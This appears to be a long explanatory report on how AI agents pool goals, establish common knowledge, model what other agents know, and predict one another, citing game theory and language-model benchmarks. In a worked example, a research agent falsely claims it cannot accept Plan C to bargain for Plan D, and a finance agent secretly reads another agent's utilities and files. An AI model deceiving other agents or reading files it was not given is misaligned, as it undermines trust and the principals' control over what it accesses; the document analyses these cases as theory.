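| Y | 1% | 19% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Z | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90.2% |
| Each agent's expected utility | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.81 | −0.51 |

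Logarithmic pooling benefits both agents because it moves probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour, whereas linear pooling leaves both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one agent better off without making another worse off.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't make both agents gain either. The pooled probability of X lies between the two agents' own probabilities, so it is too low for the agent with the higher probability if that agent gives X more than 50%, and that agent loses. Otherwise, the other agent gives X less than 50% and loses because the pool makes X more likely. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this. Even when a member gains, some of the subagents that make it up may not. For example, an agent acting for a whole team could benefit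 from a merger that made some people on the team worse off.

These impossibility results depend on using the same distribution for an agent's behaviour and its goals. Suppose agent 1 wants X but brings it about only 30% of the time, while agent 2 wants Y but brings about X 70% of the time. Pooling their distributions with equal weights by either method gives each outcome a 50% chance, so both agents gain even though there are only two outcomes. If the distributions are pure forecasts, a gain in this model doesn't mean the pooled forecast is more accurate. For example, both agents in the table give Z an 80% chance, and the logarithmic pool raises it to 90% without any new evidence.

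The model also fits ordinary goals poorly. Doubling an agent's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged in Nash's theory, but here it would raise agent 1's probability for Z from 80% to about 95%, making it a different agent. The model assumes that an agent acting alone draws an outcome at random from its own distribution, and it compares mergers with that baseline. If agent 1 could choose Z every time instead, its utility would be −0.22, which is better than under either pool, so it would veto both mergers.

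## Working out what another agent can see

Agents that don't merge have to keep dealing with one another, and the results depend partly on what each thinks the others know. *Perspective-taking* means working out what another agent can observe, and therefore what it does and doesn't know. This is different from working out what the agent wants, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the finance agent might know exactly how the research agent values each plan without knowing whether the research agent has read finance's budget.

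Two agents may see the same thing differently. A 6 painted on the floor looks like a 9 from the other side, and finance may see 500 spare computing hours as waste while research sees them as a safety margin. Finance also has to consider what research thinks finance can see, because research is unlikely to lie about something it expects finance to check.

### Knowledge as what an agent can rule out

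Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave a precise definition of knowledge for networks of computers, close to one that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had proposed. An agent's *view* is the information it has at a given moment, such as everything it has observed so far. An agent can't distinguish two situations if its view is the same in both, and it knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that it can't distinguish from the actual one:

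*i* knows φ in situation *s* if φ is true in every possible situation *s*′ where *v*ᵢ(*s*′) = *v*ᵢ(*s*)

In the earlier case, only research knows whether Plan C is worth 2 or −1 to it. Finance has the same view in both situations, so it doesn't know whether research can accept C. But it knows that research knows, because this is true in both situations. If finance then reads research's true utilities, its view differs between the two situations, so it knows whether research can accept C.

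By this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its view, whether or not it has done the reasoning. Real agents often know less. The definition is still useful for proving that a task is impossible, because an agent that can't do it with this much knowledge can't do it with less.

A group can know a fact in several ways, from weakest to strongest:

- Distributed knowledge: the members could work the fact out by pooling what they know. If research knows that its deadline is Friday and security knows that Plan C gives research no hours before Saturday, together they know that C is useless to research, although neither knows it alone.
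- Someone knows the fact.
- Everyone knows the fact.
- Everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for any number of levels.
- Common knowledge: the fact holds at every one of these levels.

Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that one extra level of knowledge about what others know can matter. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they all answer honestly at the same time.

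If only Alice is muddy, she sees no mud and says yes to the first question. If Alice and Bob are both muddy, each says no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. She must therefore be muddy, and Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself, so both say yes to the second question. In general, if *k* children are muddy, they all say yes to the *k*th question.

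Alice and Bob could both already see that someone was muddy, but without the father's announcement, neither would ever have worked out whether they were muddy themselves. Alice thought that she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so until the announcement she didn't know that Bob knew someone was muddy.

One public event can make a fact common knowledge, even though, as *Common knowledge revisited* points out, each agent has to learn infinitely many new facts. Every child hears the father and knows that the others hear him too, and all the higher levels of knowledge follow from that. If he had told each child the same thing secretly, it wouldn't have helped.

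### Why unreliable messages can't create common knowledge

People in one room can all hear an announcement together, but computers on a network have to send messages, which can get lost. The computer scientist Jim Gray described this problem with a story about two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured.

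General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that. B therefore can't be sure that A will attack, and needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. Each message that gets through adds at most one level of knowledge, and whoever sent the last one is always unsure whether it arrived.

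No cleverer plan can avoid this. If some plan guaranteed that the generals only attack together, one of the attacks it allows would need the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message in that attack doesn't know whether it arrived, so they would also attack if it were lost. The plan guarantees that the other general would then attack too. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this attack used as few as possible. That leaves only an attack without any messages, but the generals had not agreed to attack before they communicated.

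Halpern and Moses proved two results that explain the generals' problem. Under any plan that works, the attack is common knowledge whenever it happens. But if any message might fail to arrive, sending messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been otherwise. Agents that share a clock can still have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, because that doesn't depend on a message.

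Reliable delivery isn't enough to make a fact common knowledge. The fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same moment, since an agent whose view hasn't changed can't have learned anything. If a message might take slightly longer than expected, the sender and receiver can't be certain when they both know the fact.

In practice, agents can often accept a small risk instead. If A sends ten messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of getting lost, and then attacks regardless, the chance that B hears nothing is one in ten billion. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of common knowledge that real systems can reach, in which all agents learn a fact eventually or within a fixed time.

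These are usually enough for agreements that depend on everyone's acceptance. The three agents could decide that Plan C takes effect once a shared server has recorded three acceptances. An agent that hasn't heard the result can check the server before doing anything risky. The generals' problem returns if the teams all have to dismantle their machines at the same moment and any team that did so alone would suffer badly.

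### Two ways to avoid endless nesting

Agents can get common knowledge without messages if they can see each other and work out what each other sees. Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) built a training method on this idea in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose robots reliably see everything within a certain distance and know each other's range. If robots A and B are within range of each other, each can work out which objects the other sees, so any object in both ranges is common knowledge between them. If robot C sees them both from outside their range, it knows where they are but shares no common knowledge with them.

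The robots train together, so they all know the same decision rules. Two robots that apply the same rule to their common knowledge will choose the same joint plan without discussing it. One rule sorts the robots into pairs based on the whole group's common knowledge. Each pair then either chooses a joint action based on the two robots' common knowledge or leaves each robot to act on its own observations.

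On three battle maps in the video game StarCraft II, this method learned faster than three existing ones and eventually won about as often as the best of them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested it in a simpler game, where they randomly corrupted the signal agents used to tell whether they shared knowledge. Performance fell gradually as the errors increased, which suggests that approximate common knowledge is often good enough. The number of possible pairings is a bigger problem, since it reaches 10,395 with 11 agents, but choosing from a small random sample of them reduced performance only modestly.

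For software agents, the equivalent of facing each other is a log they can all read, with a public list of who has access. An agent that secretly reads the others' files is like robot C, because it knows more but can't rely on the others to act on that knowledge.

Another method uses only public information. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. A player can learn more from a hint than its literal meaning by considering why their partner chose it. But the partner chose it expecting this, so each player could end up modelling the other's model of them, and so on.

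Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by having every player calculate the same *public belief*, which gives the probability of each possible set of hidden cards based only on what everyone has seen. Before each turn, all the players also work out the same rule for the player about to act. The rule specifies an action for every set of cards that this player might be looking at. The player looks at the cards and follows the rule, and the others then update the public belief:

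P(cards | action) ∝ P(action | cards) × P(cards)

P(action | cards) is 1 if the rule prescribes that action for those cards, and 0 otherwise. The update therefore rules out every set of cards for which the player would have acted differently. All the players can do this calculation and get the same answer, so no player needs to represent what the others think about its own thoughts.

With two players, the method averaged 24.17 points, about 9 more than earlier learning agents. The best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards is 24.9. Uncertainty about the cards was 40% lower when the method considered why a partner acted than when it used only the literal content of the hints.

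Both methods assume that the agents are on the same team and know each other's decision rules. Agents with conflicting goals may hide their rules. Suppose finance thinks there is a 25% chance that research can't accept Plan C, and research then says it can't. If research says this only when it is true, the probability rises to 100%. If research always says it, the probability stays at 25%. If research lies half the time when C is acceptable, the probability rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%. Finance can't tell which probability is right without knowing how often research lies.

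### A false claim about Plan C

Suppose research could accept Plan C but says it can't, hoping to get Plan D instead. The outcome depends on whether finance has seen research's true utilities and whether research is right about what finance has seen.

| | Research is right about this | Research is wrong about this |
|---|---|---|
| Finance has not seen the utilities | The lie may work | Research has no reason to lie |
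| Finance has seen the utilities | The lie can't deceive finance | Research lies and finance knows it |

If finance hasn't seen the utilities and research knows this, finance has to guess whether research is telling the truth. Insisting on C gets finance 6 if research is lying and backs down, but nothing if research is telling the truth. Accepting D gets it 3, so it should insist only if it thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

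If finance has secretly seen the utilities, it can reject the claim with more confidence. But research still expects the lie to work, so it may keep refusing C and wait for finance to give in. Accusing research of bluffing may not help, because finance could make the same accusation without having seen anything. Showing research the figures would be more convincing, but finance may prefer to keep its access secret so that it can catch later lies.

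If research knows that finance has seen the utilities, it has nothing to gain by lying to finance about them. It can still refuse C and hope that finance would rather have D than no deal. If finance doesn't realise that research knows it has seen the utilities, it may misread this refusal and expect research to back down when shown them, even though research has already taken them into account.

If research wrongly thinks finance has seen the utilities, it probably won't bother to lie, and finance may get C. The same mistake can hurt both agents when C really is worth −1 to research. Research might refuse C without explaining why, because it assumes finance can see the reason. Finance might mistake the refusal for a bargaining tactic and insist on C, and the talks could fail even though both would have accepted D.

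### How well language models keep track

Language models also often mistake private knowledge for shared knowledge. Psychologists often test children for this mistake with the Sally-Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models do well on such stories, but they may have seen many similar ones in training.

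*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A *Schelling point* is an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. Two copies of a model each get an occupation and the same list of four words, and they win if they choose the same word. For example, a tailor and a surgeon might see "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompt always tells both players who knows whose occupation.

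Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten lists, with three knowledge conditions and three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games:

| Who knows the other's occupation | Expected word | Most models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | Missed it in over half of games | Almost always succeeded |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | Succeeded in about 20–30% of games | Almost always succeeded |
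| Neither player | bicycle | Succeeded in 10–30% of games when told to consider the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise | Struggled unless told to consider the other player's knowledge |

When only the tailor knew the other player's occupation, the tailor caused most of the failures. It tended to choose "fabric" or "stitches", although the surgeon had no reason to think of tailoring. When neither knew, at least one player usually chose the word for its own occupation. In their written reasoning, models often ignored what the prompt said about the other player's knowledge or got it wrong. Some described that knowledge correctly and still chose poorly.

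The expected word is debatable when neither player knows the other's occupation. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on such a short list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches", and the surgeon could reason the same way. They would win, but Rocca and colleagues would not count that win as the expected kind of success.

The study also had no human players for comparison. Two of its ten lists were for a tailor and a surgeon. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful player, also wrote the lists and judged the models' reasoning. Twelve of the 14 models were open-weight with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results are mostly about small models.

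Larger models made a similar mistake a year earlier. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which Alice gives hints about a three-digit code. The digits refer to words that Alice and her partner know but their opponent, Eve, does not. Lupu and colleagues asked models playing Alice to predict what Eve would guess. Most predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would get the code right, but she did so about 52% of the time. They made this prediction even on the first turn, when Eve could only pick one of 24 codes at random.

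Only Llama 3.1-70B avoided the mistake, although it was older than some of the other models, including Claude 3.7 and o1. It was worse than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess, but that measure can be misleading, because a model that always assumed Eve knew the secret words would be right whenever she happened to find the code, about half the time.

Models also assume that others want the same things they do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had models negotiate job offers and supply contracts in 160 pairs. Each side had a private table showing how many points each of the five issues was worth to it. A model that then read the transcripts correctly identified a negotiator's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

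Li and colleagues then gave the model the same transcripts but changed the model's points table. It identified the negotiator's top priority 67% of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's and 52% when they were reversed. Since the evidence about the negotiator hadn't changed, the model must have filled in some gaps with its own priorities. Agents with conflicting goals are therefore likely to misread each other more often than agents with similar goals.

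The model seemed better at working out what a negotiator's partner believed. It predicted the partner's stated belief about the negotiator's top priority 73% of the time, though that belief was correct only 51% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that models follow the conversation better than they follow the hidden preferences behind it. But the same model answered all the questions, so it was partly predicting its own answers.

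### Seeing from another position

Tests with pictures separate what someone can see from how it looks to them. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed four OpenAI models a person in a room from above, with a number or letter on the floor. They asked whether the person could see the symbol and, in separate images, which symbol the person would see. A 6 might look like a 9 from where the person stood, for example. These are the results for o4-mini:

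| Angle between the person's view and the model's | Whether the person can see the symbol | Which symbol the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 99% | 45% |
| 45–90° | 81% | 28% |
| 90–135° | 83% | 32% |
| 135–180° | 98% | 57% |

The model did worst at the angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suggest that it used a shortcut, turning the symbol upside down when the person faced the opposite way, and had no method for other angles.

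In another of their tests, a person standing behind a set of shelves asks the model for an item, such as the smallest star. Some compartments have closed backs, so the model has to ignore any stars the person can't see. In one comparison, o3 chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden item fitted the description and 37% of the time when one did. The models had similar trouble when the shelves were drawn in text, so poor image recognition can't be the whole explanation.

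A software agent could make the same mistake by asking a second agent to fix "the latest error" in a log that the second agent can only partly read. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models can probably do better.

### Missing ability or the wrong prompt

Some of these failures come from the prompt. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) told models to work out what a character in a story does and doesn't know before answering questions about the character's beliefs. On one set of questions about false beliefs, this raised accuracy from 41% to 86% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 89% to 97% for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step raised its accuracy only to 56%. GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently answer most of the questions but often didn't without the right instruction.

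The model can instead delete every event the character didn't witness and then answer from the shortened story. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 70% this way. Jeon and Lee argue that the strict output format for the shortened story can make models reason less well, and give an example in which a model removed an event by mistake.

Prompts seem to help less when a model has to act on what it works out. In the word-matching game, weaker models often contradicted information they had been given, even when prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. Rocca and colleagues found that more explicit reasoning improved coordination only in the most capable models. In Decrypto, most models kept predicting that Eve would find the code even when Lupu and colleagues stressed in the prompt that she did not know the secret words. Weaker models therefore seem to lack some of the necessary ability, whereas Gemini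 3.1 Pro's difficulty when neither player knew the other's occupation was at least partly due to the prompt.

Developers may be able to avoid some of these errors by recording which files each agent has opened. The finance agent could then predict how the research agent will respond to a proposal by giving a fresh copy of itself only the files that the research agent has opened. This would keep the finance agent's private information out of the prediction, though the copy might still reason more like the finance agent than the research agent.

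## Can agents fully predict one another?

If the finance agent can predict the research agent by running a copy of it, the research agent can do the same. Finance's copy of research would run its own copy of finance, which would run another copy of research, and neither program would ever finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for agents that know each other's code. More information about research wouldn't end the loop, because finance's best choice depends on research's choice, which depends on what research predicts finance will do.

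Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming that the agents play a Nash equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. This assumption doesn't explain how agents who start out unsure of each other's strategies would reach an equilibrium.

### A prediction that defeats itself

In *matching pennies*, Ann and Bob each place a penny heads or tails up at the same moment. Ann wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann predicts that Bob will play heads, so she plays heads too. If Bob can predict this, he will play tails, and her prediction will be wrong. The same thing happens if she predicts tails.

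Both agents can predict each other correctly only if both randomise. If each tosses a fair coin, each can forecast that the other has a 50% chance of getting heads, though not which side will come up, and neither can gain by doing anything else. Game theorists count this as a correct prediction because it gets the probabilities right.

Bluffing can have the same structure. Suppose finance can pay to check research's claim that it can't accept Plan C. Research wants to lie only if finance won't check, and finance wants to check only if research is lying. So if they both expect a definite pair of choices, one of them has a reason to choose differently.

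### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that play the same game repeatedly, see every move, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily each other's. Each agent has beliefs about the other's *strategy*, which is a complete rule for how to act after any history of play. It chooses a best response to those beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give any positive probability to the strategy the other agent uses. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

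Even a tiny grain of truth in an agent's beliefs limits how often it can be badly wrong. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to Bob's actual strategy, which never randomises. She must then give at least that probability to the whole sequence of moves he makes. Each time she gives his next move a chance of 50% or less, the probability she has given the sequence so far at least halves. Ten such errors would bring it down to 1 in 1,024 or less, so she can make at most nine, however long the game lasts.

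*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each agent believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. The best response to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so if the agents rule out none of these strategies, both agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The agents end up either cooperating or defecting for ever. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other agent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither considered.

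### Why the grain is hard to find

More natural beliefs can fail too. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe a version of matching pennies in which Ann and Bob each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, which they estimate from past moves. Given an estimate, one move is almost always better than the other, so each plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Because neither uses a fixed probability, neither can learn the other's strategy.

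The economist John Nachbar proved a general result of this kind. It applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which an agent can guarantee itself more by seeing the other's action before choosing its own. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no set of strategies for such a game can meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
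- Symmetry: making a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the set.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first would take with more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each agent always has a nearly optimal response in the set.

The conflict is clearest when Ann's best response is deterministic. By symmetry, Bob's possible strategies include one that always plays the opposite of Ann's move, and she loses every round against it. But if she had learned to predict that strategy, she would win.

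Foster and Young's own theorem makes the agents' payoffs private but puts no restrictions on what they believe or how they learn. In their example, the loser buys the winner a prize that depends on which sides of the pennies they played. Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milkshake if both play tails. Ann buys Bob a coke if she plays heads and he plays tails, and a bag of chips if it's the other way around. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

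Let *p* be Bob's forecast of the chance that Ann plays heads. If he cares only about the current round, he will randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him:

*p* × *u*(buy cone) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(eat chips) = *p* × *u*(drink coke) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(buy shake)

Only finitely many sequences of moves could have occurred by any given round, so *p* can take only finitely many values. If Bob's tastes come from a continuous range, there is zero probability that they satisfy the equation exactly for any of these values. He therefore plays either heads or tails with certainty, and so does Ann. But two confident predictions can't both be right in this game, so at least one player is predicting badly.

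Foster and Young extended this to agents that plan ahead. In games like this one, at least one agent's forecasts remain substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds. The theorem requires that each agent's payoffs be drawn independently from a continuous range and be visible only to that agent, and that agents always choose the exact best action.

That last requirement matters a great deal, because the theorem is a smaller obstacle for agents that will accept a nearly optimal result. Suppose winning is worth 1 and the private part of each payoff varies by at most 0.01. If both agents ignore their private payoffs and toss fair coins, each can forecast the other's probabilities perfectly, and each loses at most 0.01 per round compared with playing optimally.

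Averages are also easier to predict than individual moves. In matching pennies, if each agent responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. An outside observer could predict these frequencies well even though the agents never learn to predict each other's next move.

### Beliefs that no model can contain

The regress also limits which beliefs about beliefs a single model can represent. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), use the word *assumption* for an agent's strongest belief, the one that implies all its others. Their paradox concerns this sentence:

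Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

A contradiction arises when Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she should think his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she should think his assumption is wrong.

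The formal proof uses what each agent considers possible instead of the word "wrong". A model contains a set of possible states for Ann and another for Bob. In each of its own states, an agent considers at least one of the other agent's states possible. An agent believes a statement if it is true in all the states the agent considers possible, and assumes the statement if it is true in those states and no others.

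Let *D* be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob has ruled out the state she is in. Suppose that in some state *x*, Ann believes that Bob assumes her state is in *D*.

- If *x* is in *D*, take any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible. Bob considers every state in *D* possible there, including *x*. But since *x* is in *D*, he must have ruled *x* out.
- If *x* is not in *D*, Ann considers possible some state in which Bob has not ruled *x* out. But Bob considers only states in *D* possible there, so *x* must be in *D*.

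No such state *x* can exist. Brandenburger and Keisler use this to prove that no model contains every belief that each agent could hold about the other and that the model's own language can express. More exactly, suppose the agents can describe the model in first-order logic, which includes "and", "not", "all" and "some". Then there is always a statement about one agent that is true in some state but that the other agent never assumes.

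A simpler counting argument shows that no model can have a separate state of mind for every set of the other agent's states, because there are always more sets than states. The paradox is stronger because it applies even when the agents are limited to statements they can write down.

Some weaker requirements avoid the paradox. Brandenburger and Keisler show that complete models exist if agents only have to be able to believe each statement, without assuming it, if only one agent needs a full range of assumptions about the other, or if the language has no "not". Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, explain why "not" matters. In a complete model, any operation on statements that the language can express must leave the truth of some statement unchanged, but "not" always changes it.

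Adding agents doesn't make full prediction possible. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gives a short proof for belief chains of any length, such as one in which Ann believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes something about Ann. Banning direct self-reference may not help either. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, uses an endless series of pairs of agents, where each pair's beliefs concern only later pairs, and still reaches a contradiction.

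Ann may still predict correctly what Bob does. Finance can predict whether research will accept Plan C even if it can't hold every possible assumption about research's beliefs. The paradox is a bigger problem for game theorists, because some of their explanations of how rational agents play rely on complete models.

### Breaking the regress by randomising

Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a solution in 2015. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can ask whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number *p*. That program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above *p*, and no if its probability of outputting 0 is above 1 − *p*. If the probability of outputting 1 is exactly *p*, the oracle can answer at random.

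Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a program that queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions *a* and *b* without simulating anyone. Let *V*(*a*) and *V*(*b*) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

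½ + ½(*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*))

and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. It chooses *a* if the answer is yes and *b* if it is no. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and then so does the agent. If Ann and Bob both choose this way in a single round of matching pennies and know each other's programs, the only consistent outcome is for each to play heads half the time.

This produces a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all ordinary computable strategies. An agent can give each strategy a positive probability, and its best response is also in the set because it can compute that response with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof that such agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so the agents come close to equilibrium in any computable repeated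 game whose rules they know.

An agent that doesn't know the rules and always chooses the response it thinks is best may avoid a safe action forever because it wrongly believes the action could be disastrous. *Thompson sampling* adds some exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of its best response approaches 1 over time in every computable game.

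These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they drop some of the theorems' assumptions. The set includes randomising strategies with no deterministic counterpart, which violates Nachbar's purity condition. Foster and Young's argument relies on payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, but here the payoffs must be computable, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

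### Why this is not a practical algorithm

No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although there may never be a way to tell how close the guesses are. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever finish by outputting "no" until the other program finishes and "yes" from then on. The guess is eventually right, but as long as it is "no", nobody can be sure it won't change.

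Leike and colleagues describe a method that searches through tables of provisional answers. At stage *k*, a table lists answers to the first *k* questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, and the method checks the table by running the programs in those questions for *k* steps. By stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible tables. The search doesn't have to examine them all, but a negotiation would need far more than ten questions, and the answers aren't guaranteed to be accurate at any stage.

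The agents also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players, though they think it may be more plausible for members of a common culture or for subagents of one system. In the earlier example, two companies each prefer a different message format but mainly want their formats to match. Depending on which oracle they share, both could choose free-form language or both could choose the structured format. If each company used a different oracle, both could predict confidently and still choose formats that don't match. A shared oracle therefore settles part of what the agents would otherwise have to negotiate.

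### Agents that also predict themselves

An agent can also predict its own future actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that do this and use their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of the same AI model, for instance, are likely to act alike.

Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. An agent that reasons this way cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

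Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. The grain of truth again comes from reflective oracles, so these agents are no easier to build.

Many decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning because one agent's choice to cooperate doesn't cause the other to cooperate, and defecting leaves an agent better off whatever the other does. The reasoning also relies on a good estimate of *q*. Copies of one model may act quite differently if they have different principals and instructions, and an agent that overestimates the similarity could cooperate with one that defects.

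### Whether agreement depends on prediction

Agents that can't predict each other can still reach agreements. Suppose finance makes research a final offer of Plan C. Research gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it should accept, whatever finance was thinking. Research only has to know what the plan is worth to it and be confident that the others will carry it out. Working out what an offer is worth can still require thinking about the other side, as when a seller knows more than a buyer about the goods.

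If the offer isn't final, the research agent needs a forecast. Holding out for Plan D, which is worth 3, makes sense only if the agent thinks it has more than a two-in-three chance of getting it.

Choosing the best demand also requires a forecast. In Nash's demand game, both agents get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will demand either 40% or 60%. If she demands 40%, she gets it in both cases. Demanding 60% is better on average only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that he will demand 40%. If both agents are too optimistic, they both demand 60% and get nothing. But Ann can always guarantee a deal by demanding less, so if she can't predict Bob, she may have to accept a smaller share to be sure of an agreement.

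Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can learn to predict perfectly that both will defect forever.

Agents can sometimes choose a rule that removes the need to predict one another. Under one such rule, finance and security end the talks often enough after research rejects Plan C that research gains nothing by lying. Finance and security have to know what research could gain from a lie, and research has to believe that they would end the talks, but finance and security don't have to predict whether research will lie.

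## When agents hold different models of the same dispute

A rule that deters lying works only if the agents calculate it from the same figures. Finance and security can stop research from lying about Plan C by approving Plan D at most two thirds of the time after research rejects C, but they get that limit by assuming D is worth 3 to research. If finance thought D was worth 4, it would want to approve D at most half the time. Finance and security would then disagree about how often to approve D, even though both were following the same rule.

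Agents that all prefer a deal to no deal can make incompatible demands for at least three reasons:

- They expect different equilibria. Each agent's strategy would work well if the others followed the same plan, but they are following different plans.
- They have different priors. A *prior* is the probability an agent gives to something before it sees further evidence, such as the chance that another agent is bluffing.
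- They apply different standards of fairness. They see the situation in the same way but disagree about which of the mutually beneficial outcomes is reasonable.

Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) describes the problems of selecting equilibria and priors.

### Expecting different equilibria

Clifton's first example is a repeated game of *Chicken*. In each round, each player either insists or gives way, and both do badly if both insist. The averages in the post imply that player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1 when player 2 gives way, and that they get −1.5 and 2 when player 1 does. If the game goes on indefinitely, almost any sequence of moves that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium, as long as the players punish anyone who departs from it.

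Taking turns gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Player 2 might instead want equal payoffs, which requires player 1 to give way in 12 of every 19 rounds and gives each of them about 0.9. If player 1 insists in half the rounds and player 2 insists in 12 of every 19, both will insist at once in at least 13% of rounds. Each may then punish the other for breaking an arrangement that the other never accepted.

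Agents can clash even if they agree about what is fair. Suppose two agents both want to take turns, but each expects to go first. Both then insist in every odd round and give way in every even one. Two companies could each train agents to take turns, see them do so perfectly in tests against copies of themselves, and discover the problem only when the companies' agents met. Clifton concludes that developers can't establish that an agent is safe by studying it in isolation.

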